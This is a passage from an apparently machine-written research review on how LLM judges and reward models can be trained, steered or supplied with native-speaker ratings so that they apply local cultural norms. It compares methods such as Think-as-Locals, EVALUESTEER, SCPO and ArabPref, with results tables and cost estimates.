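- **Correctness** is +1 if the judge picks the answer labelled as better and −1 if it doesn't.
- **Appropriateness** is the probability the judge gives the correct verdict after writing its criteria, minus the probability it gives that verdict without them.

The second part rewards criteria that help the judge reach the right verdict. Removing the correctness reward reduced accuracy the most, while removing the appropriateness reward made the judge's output less stable.

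Zhang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on CARE, HelpSteer3 and their own data. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of the two benchmarks.

| Judge | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 62.6 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| 14 billion | 63.6 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
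| 32 billion | 71.4 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 |

After training, even the smallest judge beat the untrained Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0 on CARB. Much of the gain probably came from the training data, because RM-R1, another judge that reasons before choosing, rose from 54.6 to 75.5 when the researchers retrained it on the same data. The two methods then differed by only 3.3 points at this size.

The method also made the judge respond more to cultural content and less to surface features such as wording, so it addresses both missing knowledge and habits of style. Its effect on norms is less clear, because the appropriateness reward depends on whether the criteria lead to the labelled answer, not on whether local people would agree with them. A criterion such as "Korean wives put their husbands' parents first" could earn a high reward if it usually predicted the label, even though many Korean couples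 would reject it. A native speaker can read written criteria and strike out such a generalisation, which isn't possible with a bare score.

Describing the likely errors in the judge's instructions would be cheaper, but it barely improved the judges' overall performance in *JuICE*.

### Describing the user to the judge

Steering can change which norms a judge applies without retraining it. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate and colleagues gave judges a profile of an invented user, with about 200 statements about the user's values and four about their style preferences, and asked them to pick the answer that suited this user.

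The strongest judge chose correctly 42% of the time with no profile and about 75% of the time with the full profile. Judges that saw only the relevant facts were right more than 99% of the time, though the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 succeeded when given exactly those facts. The difference of about 25 points between the full profile and the relevant facts alone shows that judges have trouble finding those facts in a long profile. Asking judges to reason first raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile described values, but it didn't help Gemini or Llama.

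Judges also followed style more often than values, by an average of 33 percentage points, when one answer matched the user's values, the other matched the user's preferred style, and the instructions didn't say which mattered more. A judge told that a user is devout and likes short answers might still choose a short reply that ignores religion over a long one that respects it. The same bias appeared when the profile had four statements of each kind, so the number of value statements wasn't the cause.

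Steering was also 1 to 2 points less accurate for users with traditional values, which are the furthest from the judges' default.

The results suggest first selecting the few relevant facts from a user's profile and showing the judge only those. They also suggest telling the judge explicitly whether to prioritise values or style, which improved accuracy. But the profiles and prompts were in English, and a developer labelling a large training set usually has no user profile to go with each prompt. Using an invented profile of a typical Egyptian would bring back the stereotypes that a personal profile avoids. Collecting real profiles would avoid this, but people would have to disclose their religion, politics and family views, and Ghate and colleagues argue that they should be able to inspect or delete this information.

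*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to steer a model without a profile. The method turns World Values Survey items into two-option dilemmas and uses the model's choices to place it on the cultural map. Changing the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt can then move it to another position. The paper reports that direct survey answers predicted choices in the dilemmas on most subjects, whereas survey-based predictions in Re3Culture were near chance. A developer could try this steering on a judge without hiring native raters, but the target would be a country's average, which would suit some users badly even if it were accurate.

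### Training a reward model for one country

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, adapted general reward models to seven countries using human preferences from PRISM. Their method, SCPO, uses the general model's scores in two ways. It first drops most pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's raters, because these teach it little about the country. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

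weight = min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

Here r is the general model's score, "chosen" is the answer the country's raters preferred, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. The further the chosen answer scores below the rejected one, the less the pair affects the reward model's training. With β at 1, a pair whose chosen answer scores 0.5 points lower gets a weight of 0.61, and one whose chosen answer scores 3 points lower gets 0.05.

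The table shows how often the reward models agreed with people from the seven countries, as an average percentage.

| Reward model | Before training | After ordinary training on each country's pairs | After the best version of SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 63.0 |

SCPO's advantage over ordinary training was about 1.3 points for one reward model and 0.2 for the other. It did better in a test on GlobalOpinionQA, where the average match with national opinion rose from 0.83 to 0.90. But that test covered only four countries, all of which SCPO had already done well on, and in one of them, Australia, the match fell slightly.

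Imposed norms would show up mainly in pairs where local raters disagree with the general model. On those pairs, the best OpenAssistant version chose the local raters' answer only 29% of the time, about the same as after ordinary training (27%). Training only on the disagreements raised that share to 63%, but agreement over all pairs fell to 47%.

Oh and colleagues treat a very high score on the disagreements as a possible sign of bias and give extreme cases less weight because these may be mistakes or harmful opinions. This is reasonable with noisy data, but if the general model strongly favours American norms, its sharpest disagreements with local people may be the ones that most need correcting. The method resembles the floor of basic rights discussed earlier, except that the general model's scores determine what falls below it.

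All the PRISM conversations are in English, and the seven countries include Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Few of the PRISM explanations that Yao and colleagues analysed mentioned values, so a reward model trained on Mexican raters' pairs may mostly learn which answers those raters found helpful. Oh and colleagues also warn that treating a country as a single culture can hide its minorities. Their approach can change the norm a judge applies, but there is little evidence that it does so for speakers of languages other than English.

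### Preference pairs for 22 Arab countries

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) introduces ArabPref, a dataset that distinguishes between Arabic-speaking countries. It pairs a preferred behaviour with a discouraged one for subjects such as dress, alcohol and public affection. The preferred answer on alcohol is strict for Saudi Arabia, allows drinking in certain venues for Jordan, and is more permissive for Lebanon. The dataset has 31,060 training pairs, half in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic.

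Native speakers checked the test material but, as far as the paper describes, not the training pairs. Google's Gemini wrote those pairs from English sources, including travel blogs and embassies' travel advice. Annotators rejected 15.25% of the English candidates they reviewed. If the training pairs had the same fault rate, about 2,400 of the 15,530 English ones would be wrong. The sources are also a problem because much travel advice tells foreigners how to avoid giving offence, and an Egyptian asking about a family dispute needs different guidance from a tourist visiting a mosque.

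Liang and colleagues trained models with DPO. GPT-4o scored the models' written answers from 1 to 5, and the models also took a multiple-choice quiz on which behaviour was appropriate in a particular country. Some of the wrong options described behaviour from other Arab countries.

| Model | Language | Written answers before | Written answers after | Quiz before | Quiz after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
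| Jais | English | 3.74 | 4.53 | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| Jais | Arabic | 3.54 | 4.31 | 39.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 3.69 | 4.41 | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 3.98 | 4.02 | 57.6% | 58.0% |

After training, Jais's written answers in Arabic got much higher scores from GPT-4o, but the model was hardly better at recognising appropriate behaviour in the quiz. It may have learned to write in a way that GPT-4o scores highly without learning much about the countries. Although CARE has far fewer Arabic questions, its native-rated pairs raised Jais's Arabic quiz score further, to 45.6%, but they did not raise Qwen's.

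The language of the training pairs seemed to matter less than expected. All three models tested scored slightly higher on written Arabic answers after training on only the English pairs than after training on only the Arabic ones. The English and Arabic pairs describe the same behaviour, so a developer without much Arabic data could use English pairs to teach a model about Arab norms.

### Where native speakers' time is most useful

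The remedies differ in what they correct and in how much they ask of native speakers.

| Remedy | Supplies knowledge | Changes the norm applied | Risk of stereotypes | Native labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on CARE's native ratings | Some, if the model already knows the basics | Possibly, but the tests mostly concern facts | Moderate, with few raters per culture | High |
| Think-as-Locals | Yes, from its training data | Only if the training labels reflect local norms | Moderate, but people can check the criteria | Low once labelled data exists |
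| Describing the user | No | Yes, for that user | Low with real profiles, high with invented ones | None for labelling, but users must share personal details |
| Moving a model on the cultural map | No | Yes, towards a national average | High | None beyond the survey |
| SCPO | Little | Partly, but least on sharp disagreements | Moderate to high | Moderate, for each country's preferences |
| ArabPref | Some, mostly in English | Yes, by country | High within each country | 40 annotators, mainly for the test data |

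Having three native speakers rate both answers in all 245,898 pairs from *Apertus 1.5* would take about 100,000 hours. This assumes four minutes per rating, about what the Arabic ratings in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* took, including a written reason. If the two answers differed in norms in 1% of the pairs, rating only those pairs would take about 1,000 hours, and the judge could label the rest.

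A developer would first have to find that 1%. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* uses a model to select pairs in which one answer fits a value clearly better, and the same approach could flag pairs for native raters. But a model that hasn't learned that it is rude to keep a hat on in a Mozambican hospital won't flag an answer that contradicts this, so native speakers would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged pairs. If 3 in a sample of 300 depended on local norms, about 2,400 such pairs in a set of this size would probably still have the judge's labels.
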